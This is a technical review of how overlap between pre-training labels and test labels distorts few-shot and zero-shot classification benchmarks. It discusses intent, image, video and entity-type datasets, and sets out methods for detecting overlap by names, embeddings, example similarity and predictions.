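# Overlap between pre-training labels and test labels in few-shot classification: how it distorts results and how to test for it

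## What few-shot benchmarks measure and how overlap enters

Few-shot classification is the task of sorting items into classes given only a few labelled examples of each class, often five, sometimes one or none. It matters wherever new classes appear faster than people can label data for them. A common case is intent classification, in which a program maps what a user has said or typed (an utterance) to a named purpose. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) gives the example of a voice assistant that must map "Set an alarm for 7am" to the intent "alarm set" before it can respond.

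A few labelled sentences cannot teach a model English, so most of its ability comes from pre-training. Pre-training here means all training before the few-shot test, including any second stage on labelled data from other datasets. Researchers build few-shot benchmarks to measure how well the ability gained in pre-training transfers to classes the model has hardly seen. If pre-training already covered some of the test classes, the score partly reflects what the model learned about them before the test. Inflation is the part of a score due to this overlap. Overlap can also lower accuracy, when a label from pre-training leads the model to a wrong answer.

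### A task with two intents

*On the Effectiveness of Sentence Encoding for Intent Detection Meta-Learning* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two intents, "create or add lists" and "remove lists". Each intent has one labelled example, "we need milk" for the first and "delete butterfly clips from my wish list" for the second. The program must then classify "i need to create a new to do list".

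The labelled examples are the support set, and the utterances to classify are the queries. An N-way K-shot task has N classes with K support examples of each, so this one is 2-way 1-shot. The candidate set is the N labels the model must choose from. Benchmark scores average over many such tasks, called episodes. Ma and colleagues ran 600 episodes of five classes each, then repeated the procedure with five different divisions of the dataset's classes.

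Classification gets much harder as the number of candidate classes grows. *Pre-training Intent-Aware Encoders for Zero- and Few-Shot Intent Classification* (Sung et al., 2023) tested an off-the-shelf text model on Clinc150, a dataset of 150 intents from ten domains, giving the model only the intent names. The model reached 94.3% with five candidates and 76.3% with fifty.

A standard method for these tasks is the prototypical network. It relies on an encoder $f$, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (its embedding) so that sentences with similar meanings should lie close together. The method averages the embeddings of the support examples $x_{n,1}, \dots, x_{n,K}$ of class $n$. The result is the prototype of that class:

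$$c_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_{n,i})$$

A query $x$ then goes to the class whose prototype is nearest. To get probabilities, the method compares distances $d$ across the candidate set:

$$p(y=n \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_n))}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(-d(f(x), c_m))}$$

With K = 1, the average is a single example, so "we need milk" has to represent every way of creating a list or adding to one, which it does poorly. The query shares the word "list" with the example about deleting, and the systems that Ma and colleagues tried classified the query as "remove lists".

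### Label names as examples

Their remedy was to treat the name of the intent as one more support example. If $y_n$ is the name of class $n$, the prototype becomes

$$c_n^{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_{n,i}) + f(y_n)\right]$$

In the two-intent task this corrects the error, because the words "create" and "remove" now enter the prototypes directly.

The name has a weight of $1/(K+1)$ in the new prototype, which is half at one shot and a sixth at five. The measured gains also shrink with more shots. Using an encoder already trained on paraphrases, Ma and colleagues found that adding names raised 5-way accuracy on Banking77, a dataset of 77 banking intents, by 7.62 percentage points at one shot and 0.18 at five. On HWU64, a set of home-assistant intents, the gains were 10.08 and 0.70 points.

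At K = 0 the sum over examples is empty and the formula reduces to

$$c_n^{\text{label}} = f(y_n)$$

This is a zero-shot classifier, which compares each query only with the class names. Large language models do much the same task when they must choose from labels listed in a prompt, as in Ganesh and colleagues' tests of 41 openly available models. Without examples, the model must rely on what it learned about those names in pre-training, so overlap between label names can affect results most at K = 0 and steadily less as examples are added.

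Label names can also describe their classes poorly. Ma and colleagues point out that in the home-assistant dataset Liu57, "music" is the label for requests to play music and "likeness" is the label for remarks about liking it. The names in MASSIVE, a large collection of voice-assistant requests, are clearer, but confusing "play music" with "music query" was still the most common error for 21 of the 41 models that Ganesh and colleagues tested. A wrong answer on a music intent therefore doesn't prove that pre-training misled the model, because the labels may be unclear.

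### Two conditions for an unseen class

Benchmark designers divide a dataset's classes into training, validation and test classes. For Banking77 the usual class split is 25, 25 and 27. A model may practise on episodes from the training classes, a stage known as meta-training, and then faces episodes from the test classes. Write $Y_{\text{train}}$ and $Y_{\text{test}}$ for the two sets of classes, and $Y_{\text{pre}}$ for the classes that pre-training covered. A test class is new to the model only if two conditions hold:

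$$Y_{\text{test}} \cap Y_{\text{train}} = \emptyset \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{\text{test}} \cap Y_{\text{pre}} = \emptyset$$

The benchmark's designer can guarantee the first condition through the class split, at least as far as class names go, but nobody running the benchmark controls the second. Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) stated both conditions for recognizing actions in videos in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*. They observed that earlier work generally met the first but violated the second by starting from pre-trained video models, and they proposed new class splits, called TruZe, that satisfy both.

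The problem is more acute with off-the-shelf encoders. Ma and colleagues used general-purpose sentence encoders unchanged, with no meta-training, so $Y_{\text{train}}$ is empty and the first condition holds trivially. Whether the test classes are new to the encoder then depends entirely on training that someone else did for other purposes and with other data.

Developers of encoders often have reason to include labelled datasets in that training because labelled data improves the product. Sung and colleagues built an encoder, PIE, by training on utterances paired with intent names. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), an account of running a public leaderboard for text encoders, describes training on the training splits of the benchmark's own tasks as a significant difficulty. The leaderboard's maintainers introduced a "zero-shot score", the percentage of the benchmark's datasets on which a model did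 not train. The well-known encoder e5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95%. According to the task list in *MMTEB* (2025), the English version of the benchmark includes intent classification on both Banking77 and MASSIVE, so the remaining 5% can directly affect intent results. Because the score counts datasets rather than classes, a model with a perfect score may still have learned "transfer money" from a different banking corpus.

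Incomplete records of training data make overlap harder to detect. The leaderboard at first displayed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data, so it hid models whose developers disclosed some overlap but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. For *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 datasets that again includes Banking77 and MASSIVE, Aarab (2026) checked public documentation and avoided models that listed the test datasets as supervised training targets, but acknowledges that undocumented overlap may remain. "Zero-shot" in that benchmark therefore means that nobody trained or selected a model on labelled examples from the test tasks, although the model may already have encountered the classes.

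### Four kinds of overlap

The two conditions treat any two classes as either the same or different, but real classes can also be related, so a model can benefit from related training classes even when the class split is correct. When Ma and colleagues trained on one part of HWU64, the training classes included "query alarm" and "remove alarm". A meta-trained model then distinguished the unseen intents "query calendar" and "remove calendar" with 95.18% accuracy, against 76.55% for the paraphrase encoder, which had no intent training. On three unseen volume intents (up, down and mute) with no closely related training classes, the meta-trained model scored 48.46% and the paraphrase encoder 51.73%. No test label occurs in training in either case. Most researchers would call the calendar result legitimate transfer, but it shows how gradual the boundary between transfer and overlap is.

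It helps to keep apart the name of a class, its meaning and its individual examples.

Name overlap occurs when a test label's name also appears among the pre-training labels, either exactly or after normalising small differences in wording. For example, HWU64, Clinc150 and Liu57 share intents such as "query weather" and "recipe", so a model trained on one of them and tested on another has already seen those classes. Sung and colleagues also treat "reserve restaurant" and "restaurant reservation" as the same name.

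Two labels can share a name but differ in meaning. Suppose a pre-training dataset used "music" for questions about who recorded a song. The name would match the Liu57 label for playing music, so a search for shared names would find overlap, even though pre-training had taught the model nothing useful about the test class and perhaps something harmful. Partly matching names cause the same problem. The video dataset Kinetics has a class "making pizza", and the test dataset UCF101 has "pizza tossing". Gowda and colleagues kept "pizza tossing" as an unseen class because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics videos.

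Concept overlap occurs when pre-training covered the meaning of a test class, whatever the class was called there. Comparing names misses this overlap when the names differ. For example, UCF101 has the class "typing" and Kinetics has "using computer", but the videos show much the same thing. Some pairs match only in part. *Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points to "drum" in the image collection ImageNet and "playing drums" in Kinetics. The first is an object and the second is an action, but a model that recognises drums has most of what it needs to recognise someone playing them.

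**Near-duplicate examples** are training examples that copy or closely paraphrase a test example. For instance, the training data might contain "please play my favorite song" and the test "play my favorite song, please". This can happen without any shared label, because pre-training may use no labels at all. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* that some of their image models had trained, without labels, on ImageNet data that was also part of the test.

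### When overlap is a fault

Hu and colleagues ask whether class overlap contradicts the definition of few-shot learning, and answer that it does from the standpoint of meta-learning. Meta-learning research studies how training on some classes produces a model that can learn new ones, and overlap defeats that purpose because the test classes are no longer new. But they hold that overlap is almost unavoidable at scale, and that it does not hinder a benchmark meant to measure how well one can quickly build a classifier from very few labels. A practitioner with five labelled pictures per class wants a working classifier and has no reason to refuse an encoder already trained on those classes.

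Zhu and colleagues take the opposite view on video classification. They write that the key idea of few-shot learning is generalisation to new classes, not merely to new samples. If a network has already seen hundreds of images from a supposedly new class, it is only generalising to new samples, but its score is counted as generalisation to new classes.

The two groups disagree over results that look much alike. Both report 5-way 5-shot accuracy for a network with no pre-training, with pre-training on images alone, and with pre-training on images and their labels:

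| Pre-training | Images (miniImageNet), Hu and colleagues | Video (Kinetics), Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| ImageNet without labels | 92.0% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet with labels | 97.4% | 86.6% |

In both columns, unlabelled pre-training adds about 20 points, and labels add another 5 to 10. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 20-point gain as evidence that good results need no labels from the source data, and they set aside labelled pre-training as an unfair upper bound. Zhu and colleagues focus on the additional gain from labels, which they attribute to ImageNet labels related to the test classes.

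Neither step measures inflation cleanly. Adding labels changes the training objective as well as the information the network gets about the classes. Zhu and colleagues infer that labels are responsible partly because their unlabelled method equals or beats labelled pre-training on some other tasks, but this evidence is suggestive and indirect. The unlabelled network was also trained on pictures of drums and elephants, so its score is not a baseline free of overlap. Hu and colleagues provide a useful check with a network pre-trained on a different collection of captioned photographs, without the shared ImageNet data. It reached 92.2% on miniImageNet, so access to the same images doesn't seem to explain the gain, although captions can also name the test classes.

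Avoiding overlap by dropping pre-training lowers accuracy considerably. When Zhu and colleagues trained without it, enlarging the benchmark's own training set from 6,400 videos to 49,325 raised their best method's five-shot accuracy from 56.9% to 69.9%, still well below its accuracy with ImageNet pre-training.

Whether the overlap is a fault depends on what the score is used to support. If the claim is that an encoder with five examples per intent will work for a bank's customers, prior knowledge of "transfer money" helps with the real task, and removing it from the test would make the estimate worse. But the claim also assumes that pre-training covers the bank's intents about as well as it covered the benchmark's. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025) illustrates the difference with examples from image recognition. An existing model can classify the latest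 dress styles because it learned the relevant knowledge in pre-training, whereas an emerging disease or a new type of harmful AI-generated content is likely to be foreign to it. A score on familiar classes is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would classify unfamiliar ones.

If researchers claim that their method learns new classes from K examples, both disjointness conditions must hold. Otherwise, the encoder may already have learned during pre-training what the method appears to learn from the examples. Hu and colleagues accept much of this argument and recommend a controlled setting without overlap for meta-learning research.

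To compare methods, Hu and colleagues propose that researchers choose any pre-training they like, report it clearly, and judge each method by its improvement over simple baselines on the same encoder. This removes the advantage of having seen more classes than a rival method. Overlap can still affect the comparison, because one method may be better at using what the encoder learned in pre-training and another at learning what pre-training did not cover. Kravets and colleagues found that the ranking of some methods changed after they removed the test classes from the shared model.

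## Finding shared labels

Researchers must find overlapping classes before they can remove them from a test or estimate how much they inflate its score. To do so, they have compared label names, the examples under each label and the predictions of trained models. Strict comparisons miss classes that have the same meaning but different names, while loose ones flag classes that are only similar.

### Whole names

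Sung and colleagues looked for shared labels by comparing the names of the intents used to train and test PIE, their intent encoder. They had trained it on 39,117 utterances from several dialogue corpora, with 252 intent names in total, and tested it on four datasets with 345 intents. Before comparing the names, they reduced each word to its stem and put the stems in alphabetical order, so that "restaurant reservation" and "reserve restaurant" both became "reserv restaur". They did this to miss as few shared names as possible.

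The comparison found 11 overlapping intents, or 3.2% of the 345. Liu54 in the table is a 54-intent version of Liu57.

| Test dataset | Shared with TOP and TOPv2 | Shared with DSTC11-T2 | Shared with SGD | All shared names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 77 |
| HWU64 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 64 |
| Liu54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 54 |
| Clinc150 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 150 |

Six of the eleven matches come from DSTC11-T2, which supplied only 11% of the utterances but 148 of the 252 names. The number of labels in a corpus may therefore matter more for name overlap than the amount of text.

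Stemming can match different forms of the same word, but not different words with the same meaning. In *Redwood*, Larson and Leach (2022) reviewed more than 700 intents from 13 datasets by hand and recorded which ones cover the same requests. They call such a pair a collision. Clinc150's "weather" collides with "get_weather" in Snips, HWU64 and MTOP, with "weather_check" in MetalWOz and with "GetWeather" in DSTC-8. The procedure used for PIE would match none of these five to "weather", because each has an extra word. Other colliding labels share no words, such as "search_screening_event" in Snips and "movie_listings" in MetalWOz.

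The 11 matches therefore probably understate the overlap in concepts. For example, SGD has no name in common with HWU64, but DSTC-8, which seems to draw on the same dialogues as SGD (both have the intent "LookupMusic"), overlaps with HWU64 on at least two intents, playing music and finding restaurants. There may also be more shared names than the table shows. PIE was also trained on 29,577 names that a program had extracted from the utterances, such as "buy movie tickets", and Sung and colleagues do not state whether they compared these with the test labels.

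Sorting the words can also create false matches. "Transfer from savings to checking" and "transfer from checking to savings" contain the same words, so sorting makes them identical although they are opposite requests. The risk is small when labels are only two or three words long.

Label names are worth checking even when developers have filtered the training texts. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CALON on 3.1 million instances from 84 sources. Its tasks include named entity recognition, which means finding mentions of things in a text and assigning each a type, such as person or medicine. They used no labelled examples from the test datasets and filtered out training texts that substantially overlapped with test sentences. Such filtering removes shared sentences, but the training data and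 the tests can still share the names of entity types.

### Substrings and single words

*Label Semantic Aware Pre-training for Few-shot Text Classification* (Mueller, Krone and colleagues, 2022) used a looser search. Its method, LSAP, further trains a language model on about 1.37 million sentences paired with labels. People labelled roughly 130,000 of these, and the remaining labels came from the titles of how-to articles or from a program that wrote labels for Twitter and Reddit posts. Ignoring capitalization, Mueller and colleagues searched for training labels that equalled or contained an intent name from Snips or from ATIS, a set of questions about flights, and found 682 examples with such labels.

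They give this as 0.005% of the training data, but the correct figure is 0.05%. The dataset sizes they list add up to 1,366,818 examples, and

$$\frac{682}{1{,}366{,}818} \approx 0.0005 = 0.05\%$$

They also found that fewer than 8,000 examples, or 0.6%, had a label that shared any word with a test label.

Even the corrected figure is of little use for judging the test, because its denominator is the number of training examples. It would be 0.05% whether all 682 matching examples had the label "play music" or were spread evenly over the 27 classes of Snips and ATIS. In the first case, the model would have seen that label 682 times before a test that supplies perhaps five examples. In the second, it would have seen each label about 25 times. Adding another 1.37 million unrelated Reddit comments would halve the percentage without removing anything the model had learned about music.

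A few-shot test samples its tasks from the test classes, so the more useful figure is the share of those classes that pre-training covered:

$$\text{class overlap} = \frac{\left|\{\,t \in Y_{\text{test}} : t \text{ matches a label in } Y_{\text{pre}}\,\}\right|}{|Y_{\text{test}}|}$$

Sung and colleagues report this share. Mueller and colleagues do not, but they mention that "PlayMusic" occurs in both their training data and Snips. Snips has seven intents, so at least 14% of them overlap by name. The number of training examples for each matched class is also worth reporting, since a label that occurs once probably matters less than one that occurs hundreds of times.

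The shared label "PlayMusic" also has two meanings. In Snips it typically refers to playing a particular song or artist, while in the LSAP training data it often refers to requests to buy or play an instrument.

Matching on single words flags far more pairs of this kind. "Play chess" would match "play music", while "listen to a song" still would not. The total of under 8,000 is surprisingly low for such a loose criterion, because Snips labels contain common words such as "get", "add" and "to", and the training labels include 110,573 how-to titles. The search may have skipped common words or treated "GetWeather" as a single word. Small decisions like these can change a count by a large factor, so anyone reporting a count should describe them.

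Mueller and colleagues then compared individual utterances. They embedded five random utterances from each Snips and ATIS intent, along with every training utterance, and inspected the most similar pairs. The closest match to a request to play the rapper MF Doom was a comment about the video game Doom, but a request to add a tune to a playlist matched a training utterance with a similar meaning. They concluded that overlap in meaning was rare, but gave no count or threshold, and five utterances cover only part of an intent.

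### Similar label names

Comparing embeddings of label names can catch synonyms that share no words. *FAMILIARITY* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to named entity recognition, with a score that measures how close the training entity types are to each test type and how often they occur. Researchers now train named entity recognition models on data that language models have annotated with thousands of entity types, and Golde and colleagues found that some of these training sets contain more than 80% of the test types.

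Let $z$ be a test type and $d$ a training type with $c_d$ mentions in the training data. An encoder $\theta$ embeds both names. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero:

$$s(z,d) = \max\big(\cos(\theta(z), \theta(d)),\, 0\big)$$

The method repeats each similarity $c_d$ times, once for every mention. It then sorts the whole list from highest to lowest and keeps the top $K$ values, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_K$. Golde and colleagues use $K = 1000$. The score for the test type is a weighted average in which the value at position $k$ has weight $1/k$:

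$$\text{Familiarity}(z) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \cdot \frac{1}{k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{k}}$$

The score for a whole benchmark is the plain average over its types.

A small example with $K = 4$ shows the arithmetic. Suppose the test type is "person" and the training data contain three types: "human" (similarity 0.8, two mentions), "location" (0.3, five mentions) and "date" (−0.1, ten mentions). Clipping sets the last similarity to zero. The sorted list begins 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, so

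$$\text{Familiarity}(\text{person}) = \frac{0.8 + \frac{0.8}{2} + \frac{0.3}{3} + \frac{0.3}{4}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{1.375}{2.083} = 0.66$$

With only one mention of "human" the score would be 0.54, and with four or more it would be 0.8.

At $K = 1000$, the first ten positions carry 39% of the weight and the first hundred carry 69%. If a test type's exact name occurs in the training data and every other mention has a similarity of 0.3, the score is about 0.57 when the name has ten mentions, 0.79 when it has a hundred and 1 when it has a thousand or more, whereas name matching would give the same result in all three cases.

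The choice of encoder changes the scores considerably. Golde and colleagues tried seven encoders, and the table shows their results for three, averaged over seven benchmarks. They recommend the encoder in the first column.

| Training set | all-mpnet-base-v2 | fasttext-crawl | distilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 0.595 | 0.883 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 0.712 | 0.917 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 0.898 | 0.973 |
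| PileNER | 0.887 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 0.874 | 0.972 |

A score of about 0.88 belongs to one of the three most familiar training sets with the encoder in the first column, but to the least familiar one with the encoder in the last. A threshold such as "above 0.8 counts as overlap" is therefore meaningful only for a specified encoder. NERetrieve scores lowest and LitSet second lowest with all seven encoders, but the order of the other three training sets varies because their scores are close together. Raising $K$ from 100 to 10,000 lowers the scores, because less similar types enter the average, but does not change the ranking of the training sets.

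Familiarity compares only label names, so it also has the "PlayMusic" problem. Two identical names get a similarity of 1 even if the annotators meant different things by them. Golde and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that annotators may apply related types such as "artist" and "musician" differently in different datasets. A broad type such as "organization" can also include narrower types that its name doesn't show. The score also doesn't reflect what the underlying language model learned before training on entity types. For intents, an embedding may also place opposites such as "set alarm" and "remove alarm" close together, because they share a topic and a word.

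The score is most useful for comparing training sets under one encoder, but it also helps in interpreting some current results. *SAM-NER* (2026) uses PileNER as one of its two training sets and reports zero-shot results on CrossNER, a benchmark covering five domains. All five were among the seven benchmarks in Golde and colleagues' calculation, where PileNER scored 0.887. A model trained on PileNER has therefore probably seen most of the entity types in CrossNER, although the test sentences may well be new to it.

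### Similar examples

Larson and Leach wanted to detect collisions automatically because developers often extend a voice assistant by adding intents from another dataset, and a collision then splits one kind of request between two labels. When they trained a classifier on Clinc150, it labelled all of the "weather" test utterances correctly. After they added HWU64's "get_weather" as a 151st class, its accuracy on the same utterances fell to 60%. Most of their detection methods compared the intents' utterances rather than their names.

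Their manual review found 285 colliding pairs. The total of 570 in their table counts each pair twice, once for each dataset, although the caption calls it a number of intents. Snips, with seven intents, has 20 collisions, and HWU64, with 64, has 103. Some collisions are hierarchical. A general banking intent may collide with both "check balance" and "transfer money", although those two do not collide with each other. The number of overlapping classes therefore depends on whether partial coverage counts as overlap.

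For two intents $A$ and $B$, each a set of utterances, they define coverage as

$$\text{Coverage}(A,B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a,b)$$

This takes each utterance in $B$, finds the most similar utterance in $A$ and averages the similarities. The result depends on which intent is $A$ and which is $B$. If $A$ is the general banking intent and $B$ is "check balance", every utterance in $B$ should have a close neighbour in $A$, and coverage is high. If the two are swapped, the general intent's utterances about transfers have no close neighbour in "check balance", and coverage falls. $A$ should therefore be the pre-training intent and $B$ the test intent to check whether pre-training covered a test class.

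Larson and Leach tested coverage on all 285 colliding pairs and 300 non-colliding pairs. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random colliding pair above a random non-colliding one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best sentence encoder reached 0.963. A simple count of shared words and short phrases reached 0.931, ahead of a second encoder at 0.898. Word matching works much better here than on label names, probably because a set of utterances contains many words, while a label name contains only two or three.

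Even with an AUC of 0.963, coverage can only produce a shortlist that a person still has to read. The listed intents form roughly 252,000 pairs across datasets, of which only 285 collide. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs would raise about 2,500 false alarms, nearly nine for each real collision.

Comparing whole datasets takes less work but is much less informative. Aarab measured how much vocabulary the 22 datasets in BTZSC share and found little overlap between different task types, such as sentiment and intent. This is evidence that the benchmark is varied, but it doesn't show whether a model's training data covered the benchmark's classes.

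Zero-shot tests still use datasets with known collisions. Four of the eight datasets that Ganesh and colleagues used for zero-shot testing in 2026 (Clinc150, Banking77, Snips and MTOP) are among the 13 in Larson and Leach's review. Leaving one of these four out of training therefore does not guarantee that its classes are new to the model.

### Matching by prediction

Another approach is to run a classifier trained on the pre-training classes over the test data and see which classes it predicts. If it assigns nearly all examples of a test class to one pre-training class, the two classes may be the same. This can work even when the training data are unavailable, as long as the model still has its original class outputs.

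Lifchitz, Avrithis and Picard (2020), in *Few-Shot Few-Shot Learning and the role of Spatial Attention*, used it to check an image network trained on Places, a collection of 365 kinds of scene. They wanted to test the network on miniImageNet, which consists mainly of objects. For each of the 100 miniImageNet classes they found the most frequent Places prediction and the share of images that received it. They ranked the classes by that share, inspected the highest ones by eye and removed six:

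| miniImageNet class | Places class |
|---|---|
| carousel | carousel |
| cliff | cliff |
| bookshop | bookstore |
| slot | amusement arcade |
| coral reef | underwater, ocean deep |
| school bus | bus station, indoor |

Exact name matching would have found only the first two. Comparing embeddings of the names would probably have added "bookshop", but could not have shown that most Places images of indoor bus stations contain a bus. Lifchitz and colleagues removed only the clearest cases and gave no numerical threshold, so weaker overlaps may remain.

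Larson and Leach tried the same measure on intents. They trained a simple word-based classifier on one dataset, ran it on an intent from another and took the share of utterances that received the most frequent prediction. The AUC was only 0.756, though they caution against comparing this directly with the coverage results because the evaluation pairs were different. The measure has two weaknesses. A classifier must choose one of its classes even for an utterance unlike anything it has seen, and with the seven classes of Snips the top share cannot fall below 14%. The measure can also miss a broad test class whose examples are divided among several narrower training classes. For instance, the image dataset CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, while ImageNet has 90 breeds.

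Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, avoid the problem with broad classes by letting several training classes map to the same test class. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the ImageNet class that the network predicts for image $i$, and $y_i$ for the image's true class in the other dataset. They look for the mapping $m$ from ImageNet classes to the other dataset's classes that gives the most correct answers:

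$$\text{assignment accuracy} = \max_m \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[m(\hat{y}_i) = y_i\big]$$

All 90 breeds can map to "dog". The network learns nothing new about the other dataset, so a high score means the old classes already separate the new ones. Kornblith and colleagues also counted the classes whose names matched ImageNet classes directly, nearly, or as a broader category.

| Dataset | Classes matched by name | Assignment accuracy |
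|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 65.1% |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 25 of 37 (68%) | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 61 of 100 (61%) | 34.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 39 of 397 (10%) | 20.2% |
| Food | 7 of 101 (7%) | 15.4% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 11 of 500 (2%) | 7.0% |
| Flowers | 1 of 102 (1%) | 7.6% |
| Cars | 0 of 196 (0%) | 4.0% |

The two measures agree on Pets but differ sharply on CIFAR-100. Kornblith and colleagues explain that CIFAR images have a much lower resolution than ImageNet's, so a network trained on ImageNet recognises them poorly even when the classes are the same. On CIFAR-100, matching by prediction therefore misses a real overlap in meaning, but it better indicates how much of what the network learned in pre-training it can apply directly.

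The lower rows show the opposite error. No car model matches an ImageNet class, yet the best mapping gets 4.0% right, about eight times the rate of random guessing among 196 classes. The network probably assigns similar-looking cars to the same unrelated ImageNet class, which the mapping then links to a car model. Accuracy on Food is also higher than overlap can explain, since seven of 101 equally common classes could account for at most 7%. A low assignment accuracy is therefore weak evidence of overlap unless it is compared with the accuracy on classes known to be new.

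High accuracy after training on the new classes is not evidence of overlap. Kornblith and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's features, using labelled flower images, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on Flowers, even though only one of the 102 flower classes matches an ImageNet class by name and the assignment accuracy is 7.6%.

A person usually makes the final decision, as happened for Lifchitz and colleagues and for Gowda and colleagues when they compared video classes. A language model can do some of the reading, but the number of shared labels it finds will depend on its instructions. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a test of identifying people, places and other entities from clues in reminiscences, gives an example from a related problem, in which answers leak into the test texts. A search for the answers' known names flagged 25 of 25,161 items (0.10%), while a language model with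 a broader definition of leakage flagged 34 of a sample of 500 (6.8%). *IRC-Bench* removed the items found by the name search and treated the higher figure as a cautious warning, since the model had marked only possible leaks.

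## How learned utterance-label pairs help and mislead

When a test label also occurs in the pre-training data, the model has usually seen both the label name and utterances paired with it. These pairs can raise accuracy on that class, but they can also lead the model to assign the label to utterances from a similar class. The intent encoder PIE is a good example to work through because its training closely resembles a zero-shot test.

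### How PIE learns from pairs

Sung and colleagues trained PIE from an existing paraphrase encoder by contrastive learning. This method uses pairs of texts that belong together, called positive pairs, and adjusts the encoder so that embeddings within a pair move closer while those from different pairs move apart. Each training utterance was paired with three texts.

| Partner | Source | Example for "please play my favorite song" |
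|---|---|---|
| Gold intent | The intent name in the dataset | "play music" |
| Gold utterance | A random utterance with the same intent name | "put on some jazz" |
| Pseudo intent | Key words that a program extracts from the utterance | "play favorite song" |

The first example comes from PIE's training data, and the other two are invented. To create pseudo intents, Sung and colleagues hand-marked the important words in 3,879 utterances, such as the action ("book") and its object ("flight"), and trained a tagger on most of those utterances. Joining the tagged words turns "Erase this track from the playlist" into "erase track playlist". The gold intent for that utterance is "remove from playlist music".

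Training uses batches of $B = 50$ utterances. Take one type of partner, and let $s_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between utterance $x_i$ and the partner $y_k$ of utterance $k$. The encoder's probability for matching $x_i$ with $y_k$ is

$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(s_{ik})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij})}$$

and the loss for that type of partner is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p_{ii}$$

The formula in the paper omits the logarithm, but the loss it names, InfoNCE, includes one. The full objective adds the three losses, with $\lambda = 2$:

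$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gold intent}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gold utterance}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}$$

The derivatives of the loss for a single utterance show what training changes:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{ii})}{\partial s_{ii}} = -(1-p_{ii}), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_{ii})}{\partial s_{ik}} = p_{ik} \quad (k \neq i)$$

Lowering the loss raises the utterance's similarity to its own partner and lowers its similarity to every other partner in the batch. The partners most similar to the utterance are pushed away most strongly. If a batch contains "play music" and "get weather", the request for a favorite song moves towards "play music" and away from "get weather". It moves away from "music likeness" only if that label, or one close to it, is also in the batch. If the training data have no such label, the gold-intent loss never directly separates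 the request from "music likeness".

At K = 0, the test compares an utterance with a set of names, as training did. The encoder always gives the same text the same embedding, so whatever training did to the embedding of "play music" applies in full when "play music" is a test label. A new name benefits only indirectly, through words and meanings it shares with the training names.

However, the exact gold names seem to contribute little to PIE's overall accuracy. Sung and colleagues retrained PIE with one loss removed at a time and tested it with all the intents in each test split as candidates.

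| Training objective | HWU64, K = 0 | HWU64, K = 1 | Clinc150, K = 0 | Clinc150, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 68.7% | 76.8% | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| Without gold intents | 68.7% | 76.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Without gold utterances | 68.7% | 75.9% | 82.7% | 90.0% |
| Without pseudo intents | 66.9% | 75.7% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

Leaving out the gold intents lowers the average score by at most 0.6 points, while leaving out the pseudo intents lowers it by up to 1.8. This limits how much the exact names can have raised the average. Particular classes could still be affected, because a gain on "play music" and a loss on similar intents could cancel out. The model can also learn much the same association from pseudo intents. For example, "play song" is not a test label, but it links the same utterances to almost the same words.

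### What training does to "song" and "favorite"

The loss compares whole sentences, so it does not identify which words make "please play my favorite song" a request to play music. Moving the sentence closer to the label "play music" can change how the encoder represents "song" and "favorite" as well as "play". Other training pairs can correct this. If "favorite" often occurs under labels for expressing an opinion, the encoder learns that the word alone does not indicate a request, but if it occurs mainly in requests for songs, the encoder learns to treat it as evidence for "play music".

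Contrastive training also changes how much each word counts. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, estimated the contribution of each word to the sentence embedding in nine contrastively trained encoders. They compared these contributions with a word's information gain:

$$\text{KL}(w) = \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{sent}}(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot)\big)$$

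Information gain measures how much the presence of a word $w$ changes the expected frequencies of the other words in the sentence. "The" changes them very little, whereas "guitar" makes words about music much more likely. In "a man is playing guitar", contrastive training increased the weight of "guitar" and reduced that of "is". Across many sentences, information gain explained 0.6% of the variation in word weights in the base model MPNet and 21.6% in a contrastively trained version. Contrastive training therefore made word weights follow information gain more closely, although most of the variation still has other causes.

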